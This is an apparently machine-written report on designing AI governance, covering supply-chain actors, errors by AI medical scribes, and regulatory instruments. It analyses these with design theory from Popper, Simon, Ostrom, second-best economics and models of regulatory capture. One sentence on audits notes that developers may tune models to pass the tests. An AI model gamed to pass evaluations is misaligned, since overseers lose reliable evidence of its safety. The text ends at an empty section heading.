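# One Framework or Separate Checks: Designing Institutions to Govern Many AI Developers

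## What is being designed, and for whom

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the body of laws, public authorities, private checks and company rules that steer how organisations build and use AI systems. Governments have put it together quickly and in pieces. Some have passed broad statutes on AI; others have stretched existing laws on medicine, privacy or consumer protection to cover it. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether the pieces should form one coherent framework planned as a whole or remain separate instruments that a government can add or repair one at a time. They also disagree about whether a single authority should run them.

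### The actors

A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts a model to use, often one that another organisation trained. Only a few developers, known as frontier developers, train the most capable models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples of American firms that train large models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier work in China has spread beyond a single laboratory to Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. The two roles overlap because a developer can also sell finished products. *Healthcare AI market heats up*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all released their own health tools in January 2026.

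Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter a copy. Others keep the weights private and sell access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between the two groups by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. As of 3 December 2026, the leading proprietary model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true gap could be longer.

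The gap was narrower, at 64 days, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Other flagship open-weight models have lagged by up to about six months. By this measure, a rule that binds only the closed developers at the frontier may have as little as two months before an equally capable model is in circulation and cannot be recalled. The firms that publish weights also do not all answer to the same government. In a single week of November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French firm Mistral released those of its Large 4 model.

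Curl and Rozenshtein place the developer in the middle of a chain of seven kinds of actor. Chip makers, cloud computing providers and data suppliers come before it, and deployers, supporting platforms and end users come after. Evaluators outside the chain test the models. Some are private, such as the nonprofit METR, and some belong to governments, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Public authority over all these organisations is scattered. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so federal agencies rely mostly on powers they already had, while the states, which enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025, supply many of the binding rules. The United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators, each for its own sector.

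Having few developers to oversee has advantages and drawbacks for a regulator, and so does having many. A few large firms are easier to watch, and each has staff to handle compliance and a reputation to lose. But they can also lobby hard enough to capture their regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Where there are many firms, one may notice another's mistake, and any single failure does less damage, but competition may push each of them to skimp on safety work that customers do not reward. Curl and Rozenshtein set out these arguments without choosing a side, and add that the balance differs between layers of the supply chain. Concentration among chip makers, for instance, makes it easier for governments to apply export controls but leaves everyone exposed if supply fails.

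### One tool in one hospital

Hospitals show how one actor's conduct affects another. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of 2,203 surveyed American hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text or images, in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from their electronic records supplier; many had both. Only 29% had developed a generative tool themselves, and the researchers suspect that "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model. Hospitals' internal rules have lagged behind adoption. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the 2024 survey, found signs that some hospitals had adopted these tools without complete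 safeguards.

The most common use is the AI scribe, found at 73% of hospitals. In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026), the family physician Gordon explains how it works. With the patient's consent, the doctor records the visit on a phone. Speech-recognition software separates the voices and produces a transcript. A large language model, a system trained to generate text, then turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor should check before it enters the medical record.

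The check does not always work. The health service in England uses 27 different AI scribes, and *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes errors collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. One patient's record showed demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result, "null demyelination". In another note, the scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that has a similar name. Such notes read fluently, so a busy doctor can miss the mistake, and often the patient is the one who notices.

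Several parties could have prevented each of these errors. The firm that trained the underlying model could have tested it on negative results. The scribe's maker could have compared the note with the laboratory record, the hospital could have tried the product on sample visits before buying it, and the doctor could have read the note more slowly. Lawyers ask which party, the "least-cost avoider", could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein work through a similar case of false medical information and conclude that reasonable people will disagree about the answer. No regulator in England has settled the question. The medicines agency has not classed scribes as medical devices, so the rules that would require testing before use do not apply.

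A supplier's conduct matters more when its product is widely used. One scribe company, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. At that volume, a flaw that spoiled one note in ten thousand would affect ten thousand notes a year, even if each hospital had made a sensible purchase.

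AI also harms hospitals that have no contract with its developer. Hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to compromise at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, Becker's Hospital Review reported, citing the security company CrowdStrike. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps, are another potential source of harm. About 30% of American hospitals already use generative AI to prepare requests for insurers to approve treatments. If an insurer responds with its own agent, each organisation governs only its half of the exchange. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can then emerge between the agents, beyond the control of any single organisation.

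### The instruments

Governments and firms have a fairly standard set of tools for these problems. One is the public safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a test finds one. Requiring developers to publish a framework meets less political resistance than most other requirements, although a detailed one can expose trade secrets.

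In an independent audit, outside specialists examine a developer's models or practices. The weakness of these audits is that developers may learn to tune models to pass the tests. Deployers can undergo similar reviews. In June 2026, for example, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026).

Incident reporting rules require a firm to tell an authority when its system fails seriously. American regulators already require such reports for medical devices and self-driving cars. For an AI model with thousands of uses, lawmakers first have to decide what counts as an incident.

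Whistleblower protections prohibit employers from firing or otherwise retaliating against employees who report dangers. Authorities depend on these reports most when outsiders cannot see whether a company is complying, for example whether its internal practices match its public promises.

Liability lets people who suffer harm claim compensation, which gives firms a financial reason to prevent harm. Courts struggle to apply liability when several firms contributed to the harm, and no firm can pay out more than it owns.

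Under licensing, or approval before release, a developer may not put a model on the market until an authority approves it. The authority therefore needs a standard for "safe enough", which is extremely hard to write for general-purpose models.

Emergency powers allow an authority to order a developer to stop training a model or to withdraw one already in use. Such an order can work when the model runs on the developer's own computers, but the developer cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

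Individual rights to notice and appeal let people affected by an AI system learn that it is involved and contest what it produces. American rules on AI medical scribes show how narrow the existing rights are. Louisiana doctors must tell patients aloud before recording, Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note, and California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read. The federal health privacy law has no specific rule on telling patients about scribes.

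### Laws, authorities and dependence

People who argue for or against "one framework" often mean different things by it. They may mean the number of laws, the number of authorities enforcing them, or how much the instruments depend on one another. A position on one of these does not determine a position on the others.

The European Union has one AI Act, but the European Commission, its AI Office and institutions in each member state all enforce it. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, has enforcement or administrative responsibilities under more than 80 laws. An American hospital that uses an AI scribe is subject to many laws and many overseers, because federal privacy rules, state notice rules and private accreditation all apply to the same recording. Merging the laws would not reduce the number of overseers unless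 the agencies were merged too.

Dependence between instruments is harder to see on an organisation chart. Two instruments are independent if each would do the same good without the other. Louisiana's spoken disclosure is nearly independent, because the patient hears it whether or not an auditor has examined the model, and lawmakers could repeal it without weakening Rhode Island's review of the note. The parts of California's law on frontier developers depend more on each other. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own published safety framework or fails to report an incident. The framework contains the promises that a lawsuit would enforce, and without the threat of a lawsuit, keeping them would be voluntary.

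Any penalty also depends on somebody finding the breach. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime showing that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. If that holds for large firms as well as individual offenders, raising a fine achieves little without audits, reports or whistleblowers to reveal violations. The evidence on regulators later in this report is more direct.

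### Modular, holistic and polycentric design

Modular design builds governance from instruments that lawmakers can adopt, change or remove one at a time. Holistic design plans governance as one framework, with parts fitted to one another and adopted together. The distinction is how much the parts depend on one another, not how many statutes contain them. A legislature could put eight unrelated instruments in a single act and later repeal any of them without damaging the rest, so that act would be modular. Five acts passed on the same day would be holistic if they shared definitions and relied on each other's reports.

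Polycentric governance means having several formally independent decision-making authorities that overlap and take account of one another. Agencies that never look at each other's work do not meet this definition, however many there are.

Writers on AI use "polycentric" for two different arrangements. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes centres of authority at different scales with overlapping jurisdictions, and attributes resilience to this overlap because one centre may catch a danger that another misses. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) instead divides the work among developers, who handle safety testing and documentation, deployers, who monitor locally, regulators, who set and enforce standards, and civil society, which criticises. Dividing the work can bring the right expertise to each task, but one party can catch another's failure only where their tasks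 overlap. If a hospital fails to monitor its AI scribe, for example, the developer's documentation will not reveal that a patient's record lists the wrong drug.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents by how much governance the interacting parties share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may accept common rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority, where any order comes from voluntary standards. A hospital can have all three kinds of deployment in one day, with one agent sorting internal requests, another working in a marketplace with common rules and a third dealing with agents from unknown parties online.

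Real systems of governance fall between a single framework and a set of separate checks. Europe's legislators wrote the AI Act as one framework, but its duties take effect in stages, and a later regulation has already moved several of the dates. American rules arrive one at a time, but a single agency may enforce dozens of them. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared eight jurisdictions, therefore treat each one's policy as a portfolio rather than looking for a single national AI law. The documents in a portfolio differ in force as well as subject. Voluntary guidance can explain a practice in detail but carry no penalty, while a statute can create a duty that depends on rules officials have yet to write.

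## What design theory says about building institutions in parts

A government that builds its AI rules as a portfolio has to know which parts it can adopt, test and repeal separately. Philosophers, economists and organisation scholars studied that question for other institutions long before AI developers existed. Each of their arguments depends on certain conditions and applies to AI only where those conditions hold.

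### Learning from one change at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society. Piecemeal social engineering changes one institution at a time to relieve a specific evil, such as unemployment, while utopian or holistic social engineering remodels the whole society to a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he preferred the piecemeal way because he thought scientific knowledge grows when people propose theories, test them and discard the errors. A reform tests a theory about society, and a government that changes many institutions together cannot tell which change produced which result. In a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, Popper therefore advised reformers to avoid any reform so complex that they could not disentangle its causes and effects.

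Simple counting supports him. The usual AI toolkit has about eight instruments, from public safety frameworks to rights of appeal. If a country adopted all eight in one act and serious incidents then fell by a fifth, it could not tell which instruments caused the fall. If it instead adopted them one at a time, measuring incidents before the first and after each one, it would have nine measurements and could credit each instrument with the change that followed it. But an instrument's effect may depend on which others are already in force, and the nine measurements would cover only nine of the 256 possible combinations.

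*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) illustrates the value of separate feedback with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind trial takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred attempts are enough. This works only if each dial clicks regardless of how the others are set. Popper's method likewise needs each institution to produce its own feedback, not just a joint result for all of them.

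Popper also doubted that anyone could know enough to plan a whole society. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, objects that Popper's only reason for calling such knowledge impossible was that nobody had enough experience of planning, and people can gain experience. Alexander still accepts the conclusion because Soviet planners tried for decades and failed. Undertakers had to make the planned 1,000 coffins even if only 800 people had died, and chandeliers grew dangerously heavy because officials measured success by the raw materials that factories used. An AI office that measured its success by the number of incident reports it received could similarly end up with many trivial ones.

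Critics also question whether small steps teach as much as Popper hoped. In the account that Econlib takes from the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, the American health system grew piecemeal, as each policy fixed one problem and caused another, which called for a further policy. Small adjustments improve a car design over decades because feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same. In what the writer David Epstein calls a "wicked" learning environment, feedback is late, missing or misleading, and past lessons may not apply. The health system has no planned counterpart to compare it with, so its history is not proof that a planned system would have done better. But the distinction between these learning environments is useful for AI regulation. A regulator of AI scribes can check millions of notes against laboratory records, while a regulator of catastrophic misuse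 hopes never to see a case and so can learn little by trial and error.

Popper accepted that his method could extend to a constitution, and he thought the two approaches differed in practice more in caution and readiness for surprises than in scale. That makes the boundary between them hard to draw. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that Popper cannot maintain this boundary with a "scientific" idea of reason that covers the choice of means but not the choice of ends. A pilot scheme can show how many dangerous models an audit catches, but two governments may read the same results and choose differently because the results cannot settle how much danger a country should accept.

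### Parts that hold together

Simon's own argument for building in parts begins with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each make watches of 1,000 pieces and keep being interrupted by telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora builds stable blocks of ten pieces, joins ten blocks into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the block he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact count of the pieces each man places gives about two thousand, so Hora's method is still much faster.

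Elections, court rulings and changes of minister interrupt legislatures in a similar way. If a government needs thirty linked provisions before any of them works, it may lose all thirty at the next election. Passing them in blocks that work alone lets it keep what it has finished. This advantage depends on the blocks being stable. A duty to file incident reports, for example, is not a stable block if nobody has funded the office that receives them.

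Simon called the structure that makes such blocks possible near-decomposability, and he defined it with a matrix whose entries r(i, j) are the strengths with which parts i and j act on each other. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups such that every large r lies inside a group and every r between groups is smaller than some small number ε. Each group then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends on them only through their totals or averages.

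Herbert Simon's illustration is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, while the rooms take days to converge. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. In AI governance, the rules on AI medical scribes might make up one room, because patient notice, review of the draft note and hospital accreditation all affect the same consultation. Rules on halting a frontier model would be another. A state could adjust the scribe rules this year without consulting anyone about the halting rules. Over a decade, the two sets of rules would still affect each other through totals such as the money firms spend on compliance or the public's trust in AI.

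Simon warned that this is a strong property that very few conceivable systems have, although he found it common in nature and in organisations. He also noted an exception in economies, where most industries trade heavily with only a few others but household consumption is tied to nearly all of them. Information about developers plays a similar role in AI governance. Auditors, courts and officials with emergency powers all need to know what a model did and what its developer knew, so poor information affects all of them.

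Other critics doubt that societies divide into rooms at all. *Complex systems* (2011) objects that labour unions and business lobbies are not contained within the state, and that one lobby can influence both a government department and a healthcare system's strategy. An AI developer that sells models to hospitals, advises legislators and supplies tools to other firms has the same reach. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that Simon held to his picture as late as 1996 and never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies many agents who keep adjusting to one another. For a regulator, this means the r's can change. Two rules may hardly interact until firms find a way to use the gap between them, for example by moving a product out of a strictly regulated category into a neighbouring one.

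### Many centres

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued for many authorities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They were responding to American reformers who saw a metropolis with dozens of municipalities and special districts as a muddle and wanted one government for the whole area. Their reason was that different public services suit areas of different sizes. The people who share a polluted river basin are not the same group as the people who share a street patrol, so a single boundary will be too small for one service and too large for the other. A small city can also decide which services its residents need and buy them from a larger producer, as some Californian cities did from Los Angeles County.

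The three scholars did not assume that many centres would work well together. Independent authorities might take account of one another by competing, making contracts or taking disputes to a common body, and the scholars treated whether they did so as a question to investigate case by case. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, did much of this work, first comparing police forces and then studying shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she found that lasting arrangements usually had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with repeated offences and, where the resource was large, several nested layers of organisation.

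For AI, the argument from size leads to different conclusions about detecting a danger and stopping it. A doctor or patient is best placed to notice a wrong drug name in an AI-written note, which favours local complaint channels. But only the firm that runs the model can correct the error for everyone. Local authorities may therefore detect problems they cannot fix, so their reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them.

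Several centres can also ease Popper's counting problem. Fifty American states could try fifty of the 256 combinations at the same time, while one national government could try only one. But comparing the states is reliable only if each state's rule affects that state alone. If a developer responds to California's reporting duty by changing its practice everywhere, the rule also affects Texas, and a researcher who compares the two states will underestimate its effect.

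Competition between centres also has a weakness here. Residents who leave a city because they have suffered from its government give evidence that it is badly run. When a developer moves to a lenient jurisdiction, most of the harm may fall on people who never chose its regulator. Under such regulatory arbitrage, competition rewards weaker rules.

### When one missing part changes the rest

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the most precise argument against judging parts singly, in a 1956 paper on the theory of the second best. They considered a society that maximises its welfare F(x₁, …, xₙ) within what its resources and technology allow, written Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the best point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, where the subscripts mark the effect of a little more of that good. Now suppose that something blocks the condition for the first good, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·Φ₁/Φₙ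 with k different from 1. The best remaining choice for each other good then satisfies

Fᵢ = λΦᵢ + μCᵢ

where λ and μ are the prices of the two constraints and Cᵢ is the amount by which good i shifts the blocked condition. The old rule was Fᵢ = λΦᵢ. Unless the C terms vanish, a government that keeps to the old rule for the other goods makes things worse than they need be.

The usual example is a monopolist who charges more than the cost of production. As long as nobody can correct that price, setting every other price equal to cost is generally no longer best. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that pricing at cost is still best for goods that do not interact with the monopolist's, which are those whose C is zero in the formula. *Theory of Second Best* therefore goes too far in claiming that the best remaining outcome requires departures from all the other conditions. The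 theorem matters exactly where Simon's r's are large.

Here is an AI version with invented figures. A hundred people use a hosted model, and each suffers 4 units of harm a year. An open-weight rival outside the regulator's reach does 10 units of harm a year to each user. A strict rule would cut the hosted model's harm to 1 unit per person but make it so restrictive that 40 people would switch to the rival. Total harm would rise from 400 units to 460, with 60 from the hosted model and 400 from the rival. A moderate rule that cut the hosted model's harm to 2 units per person and drove away 10 people would lower the total to 280. If the regulator could bind both models, the strict rule would be best, with a total of 100. So the right strictness for one developer depends on whether the regulator can reach the other.

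An obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* argues more generally that the theory works on the blackboard, but that public questions call for plausible reasoning rather than proof. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that a rule can fail, not how large the correction should be in a given case or in which direction. Their proof does not favour leaving things as they are either, since the existing arrangement is also an untested combination. A planner who wanted to apply the theorem in full would need to know every interaction, which is the knowledge Popper thought planners lack. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt separate repairs but does not show a planner how to do better.

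Some writers on AI use "second best" more loosely. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) call private standards, which firms and other interested parties agree on and adopt voluntarily, the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI. They mean that real institutions should be compared with each other and not with an ideal. They conclude that standards adapt faster and cross borders more easily than traditional regulation, though nothing binds firms to them and industry may capture the process. The advice to compare real institutions is sound, but Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about how the parts of a system work together. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a complete analysis would cover every possible arrangement, but they mostly compare two. Voluntary standards may work better or worse depending on whether a statute backs them.

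Starting from the same concern, Alexander proposes multifaceted social engineering, which tackles one set of intertwined problems together. This is a middle course between the two options Popper offered, single repairs and the reconstruction of society. Alexander supports it with an image from evolutionary biology, in which every possible mix of policies is a point on a map and its quality is the height of the ground. A reformer who accepts only steps that lead uphill will climb the nearest hill and stay there, even if there is a mountain across the valley. Alexander's examples of crossing the valley are Roosevelt's New Deal and the Attlee government's reforms after the Second World War, which were broad packages that did not plan every detail.

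Some other critics add that single repairs are too slow for countries whose institutions need rapid change. The weak point of the whole argument is that reformers cannot tell beforehand whether a better arrangement exists. The two cases are successes identified in hindsight, and both came when depression or war had made voters willing to bear disruption. They show that a package of reforms can succeed, but not how often packages fail.

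### Enough instruments for the goals

Whether the parts come singly or together, there must be enough of them. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, worked out the minimum in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Suppose y = Ax + b, where y lists the values of the goals, x lists the settings of the instruments, A is a table of each instrument's effect on each goal, and b lists the values the goals would take without the instruments. A government can reach any chosen set of goals only if A has as many linearly independent columns as there are goals, so it needs at least as many instruments as goals. Columns are linearly independent when none is a weighted sum of the others. This is a narrower sense of "independent" than the one lawmakers use when they ask whether one rule works without another.

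Take the goals of seeing a danger and stopping it, and suppose that one unit of effort has these effects:

| Instrument | Effect on seeing | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 0 |
| Public safety framework | 1 | 0 |
| Power to halt a model | 0 | 2 |

A government with only the first two instruments has as many instruments as goals, but it cannot stop anything because both instruments act on the same goal. A government with reporting and the power to halt can reach any target, as long as each instrument can be as strong as the target requires. Counting laws would not distinguish the two governments, since each has two instruments.

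Using one instrument for two goals also causes problems. Suppose the only tool is a fine on any developer whose model causes harm. A larger fine gives developers a stronger reason to withdraw a dangerous model but also a stronger reason to conceal the harm, so no size of fine serves both withdrawal and disclosure. Adding a second instrument, such as a separate and heavier penalty for concealment, lets regulators use the first fine to encourage withdrawal.

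Seeing dangers and stopping them also depend on each other. If S is the share of dangers that someone notices in time and T is the share of those that someone then stops, the share prevented is S × T. With both at one half, a quarter of the dangers are prevented. Raising S to 0.9 increases that to 45%, and raising T to 0.9 as well increases it to 81%. If T is zero, as it may be for a model with public weights, noticing more dangers prevents none of them. Money should generally go to the weaker of the two, if a unit of improvement costs about the same in each.

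Tinbergen assumed that the government knows what its instruments do. William Brainard, an American economist, dropped the assumption in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Let the result be y = ax, where x is the effort and the effect a is uncertain, with mean m and standard deviation σ. If the government wants y to come as close as possible to a target y*, measured by the average squared miss, the best effort is

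x = m·y* / (m² + σ²)

which is less than the effort y*/m that would be right under certainty. With several uncertain instruments whose errors are unrelated, the government should use all of them, each in proportion to m/σ². A single goal can thus deserve more than one instrument.

The gain can be large. Suppose the goal is a certain improvement in detection, scaled so that y* = 1, and each instrument has m = 1 and σ = 0.5. With reporting alone, the best effort is 0.8 and the average squared miss is 0.20. With reporting and audits together, the best effort is 0.44 on each and the average squared miss falls to 0.11. If the two instruments' errors are perfectly correlated, it returns to 0.20. That could happen if auditors relied on the same internal test results that the developer puts in its reports. The gain therefore depends on how far the instruments share errors, which can't be judged from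 the number of instruments.

Brainard's other finding, that an uncertain government should do less, applies less well here. He squares the miss, which counts overshooting and undershooting as equally bad. That is reasonable for an economy close to full employment, but failing to stop a model that could help someone build a weapon may do far more harm than stopping a harmless one, which makes a gentle first step much harder to justify. The case for spreading effort across instruments still holds as long as their errors differ and adding an instrument is not too burdensome.

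W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, related the number of responses a regulator needs to the variety of things that can go wrong. His law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), applies when any one response produces different outcomes for different disturbances. A regulator that faces D kinds of disturbance and has R kinds of response then cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes below D/R. With 12 kinds of failure and 3 remedies, there will be at least 4 different outcomes. To hold everything to one acceptable outcome, the regulator needs at least 12 remedies.

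The regulator must also be able to tell different kinds of failure apart. If its reporting form has 3 categories and it responds to each with one fixed remedy, it will never use more than 3 remedies, even if the statute lists 6. Adding a seventh remedy would not help, but a form with more categories would let the regulator use the remedies it already has. Detection and enforcement again limit each other, here through the number of failures the regulator can distinguish.

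Emergency powers only partly escape Ashby's law. An order to switch off a hosted model ends a drug-name error and a cyberattack alike, so one response can bring many disturbances to the same outcome. But an authority still needs milder responses for lesser failures, because switching off the model also takes away hospitals' AI scribes, and an authority with no other remedy will hesitate to do that for anything short of a disaster.

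### Two instruments worth more together

Suppose that requiring developers to report incidents is worth 2 units by itself, protecting whistleblowers is worth 1 by itself, and doing both is worth 6. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual values. In this example the two instruments are complementary, because together they are worth 3 units more than the sum of their separate values.

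The extra 3 has a plausible explanation. A developer might save $200,000 by hiding an incident and face a $1 million fine if caught. If inspectors find one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine is $100,000, so hiding is profitable. Only honest firms report, so the duty to report has some value but not much. Protected employees might raise the chance of discovery to three in ten. The expected fine would then be $300,000, more than the firm saves, and firms that used to hide incidents would begin to report them. Whistleblower protection has limited value without the duty, because employees can reveal an incident but can seldom point to a law that their employer broke.

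A legislature that asks experts to value each measure by itself will hear 2 and 1, which add up to half the true total. Suppose further that each measure costs 2.5 units to run:

| Measures in force | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting duty only | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Whistleblower protection only | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Both measures fail when judged one at a time, so a careful legislature rejects a pair that would have produced a net gain. This is a small example of Alexander's valley, where each step taken alone makes things worse. Popper's method can go wrong here even when a government follows it honestly. A country that introduces the reporting duty this year, reviews it next year and finds a loss of 0.5 will repeal it before introducing the second measure.

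Lawmakers can also do damage by removing a part. If a government has both measures and drops whistleblower protection to win votes for the rest, it loses 4 units, though it might expect to lose only the 1 that protection was worth alone. The remaining reporting duty is worth 2 and costs 2.5, so it now costs more than it is worth, even though nobody changed it. American legislators have already dropped a whistleblower title from one AI measure. Removing the reporting duty instead would lose 5 units, although it was worth only 2 alone.

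The theory of the second best also applies here. If whistleblower protection is politically impossible, the reporting duty that would have been ideal alongside it may be the wrong one. A long, detailed form is valuable when insiders can expose false answers. Without whistleblower protection, it may collect more unverified claims, and a shorter form that asks for facts an inspector can check, such as when a service went down, may work better.

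### A test for separating two instruments

A designer can use the same table to test whether to decide on two instruments together or one at a time. For each instrument, the designer estimates its value alone and its value once the other is in force. The reporting duty ranges from 2 to 5 and whistleblower protection from 1 to 4. If an instrument's cost falls outside its range, the designer can decide on it first, because the answer is the same with or without the other, and then judge the second instrument given that decision. The two need a single decision only when both costs fall inside their ranges, as 2.5 does here.

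Complementary instruments can therefore still be adopted separately if their costs are low enough. If each costs 0.5, both measures are worth adopting in either order, despite their strong interaction. If a reporting duty costs 1 and whistleblower protection costs 2.5, the duty passes by itself. Protection would have failed alone, but it adds 4 once the duty is in place, so it passes too. The rule also works for instruments that duplicate each other, where each adds less value when the other is present.

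Lawmakers will rarely have such figures, but they can test for the interaction by removing one instrument from the draft and asking two questions. Has the other lost something it needs, such as a filing, a definition, a legal duty to enforce or a person who would know of a breach? Would any firm or employee now behave differently towards the instrument that remains? By both tests, Louisiana's spoken disclosure and Rhode Island's review of the note are independent, while reporting and whistleblower protection depend on each other. If some places have tried one measure, some the other, some both and some neither, researchers can estimate the interaction from results, as long as the same developers are not adjusting to all the rules at once.

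Two instruments that need a joint decision do not always need a single authority. Whether they do depends on how much the officials running one must learn from those running the other, since Simon's groups stay manageable when only a summary passes between them. A labour agency that protects a dismissed employee needs the AI office to tell it only whether the danger the employee disclosed fell under the reporting duty. The AI office can do that in a letter, so a legislature could pass the two measures in one act and leave them with two agencies. If the labour agency had to reconstruct the whole technical investigation before it could rule on the dismissal, the case for one authority would be much stronger.

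## Formal models of several regulators and several developers

The labour agency and the AI office in the last example were both honest, but economists who model regulation often drop that assumption. A second agency is then useful even if it adds no expertise, because a firm finds it harder to buy the silence of two officials than of one. Researchers who model AI developers similarly assume that a firm will cut corners when that is profitable, and work out which rules would make it unprofitable.

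### Splitting regulators to resist capture

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that a government can protect itself against capture by dividing supervision among several regulators, even if it trusts none of them. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, presents a simpler version. The government pays a monopolist to supply a public service. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can claim that its costs are high and keep the difference, so the government appoints a regulator with two sources of evidence. Each source sometimes proves that costs are low and otherwise shows nothing. A regulator who finds proof can report it, or hide it in return for a favour such as a well-paid job. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so a favour that costs the firm 1 is worth only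 k to the regulator, where k is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the firm gains 10 by hiding its low costs, k is 0.5, and each of two sources independently yields proof half the time. A single regulator who controls both sources will have proof three times in four. The firm would pay up to 10 for silence, which is worth 5 to the regulator, so the government must offer a reward of 5 for each report of proof, at an expected cost of 3.75. Now suppose two regulators, A and B, control one source each. When A has proof, B also has it half the time. If B reports, the firm has nothing left to hide and A gets no favour, so hiding proof is worth only 2.5 to A on average. The same holds for B. The government must therefore offer each a reward of 2.5, and because each finds proof half the time, the total expected cost is 2.5.

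In general, let R be the firm's gain from concealment, b the probability that both sources find proof and o the probability that exactly one does. The expected reward is kR(b + o) with one regulator and kRo with two. Because keeping regulators honest costs less with two, the government can also buy a better service. With one corruptible regulator, it orders less from firms that claim high costs, since a smaller order makes a false claim less profitable. Adding a second regulator lets it order more, but a low-cost firm that neither regulator catches then keeps a larger profit.

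For an AI developer, the hidden fact might be a failed safety test. One agency could read test results and another could take reports from staff. A developer that offered a job to an official at the testing agency would gain nothing if an employee had already reported the failure to the other agency. The comparison is loose, because the government in the model buys the firm's product and rewards officials for what they find, which few governments do.

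The result also depends on the two regulators not colluding. If they act as one, the government pays as much as it would with a single regulator. Each regulator must also decide whether to hide its proof before learning what the other has found. If they can share findings first, the expected cost is again as high as with a single regulator. This is a problem for polycentric governance, whose authorities take account of one another, but agencies could file their findings before sharing them. Laffont also warns against letting regulators supervise each other, because officials who hold power over one another can easily trade favours. Countries where favours are easy to arrange gain the most from splitting their regulators, but also have the most trouble preventing them from colluding.

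Separating regulators can also improve the search for evidence. In a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that Laffont describes, the government can reward a regulator only according to the resulting decision. A regulator who has found a good reason to approve a project then has no incentive to look for a reason against it, since evidence on both sides leads to no decision and no reward. Two regulators search harder when one looks for reasons to approve and the other for reasons against. An agency with a duty both to promote AI and to police it would face the same problem.

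### The costs of a second regulator

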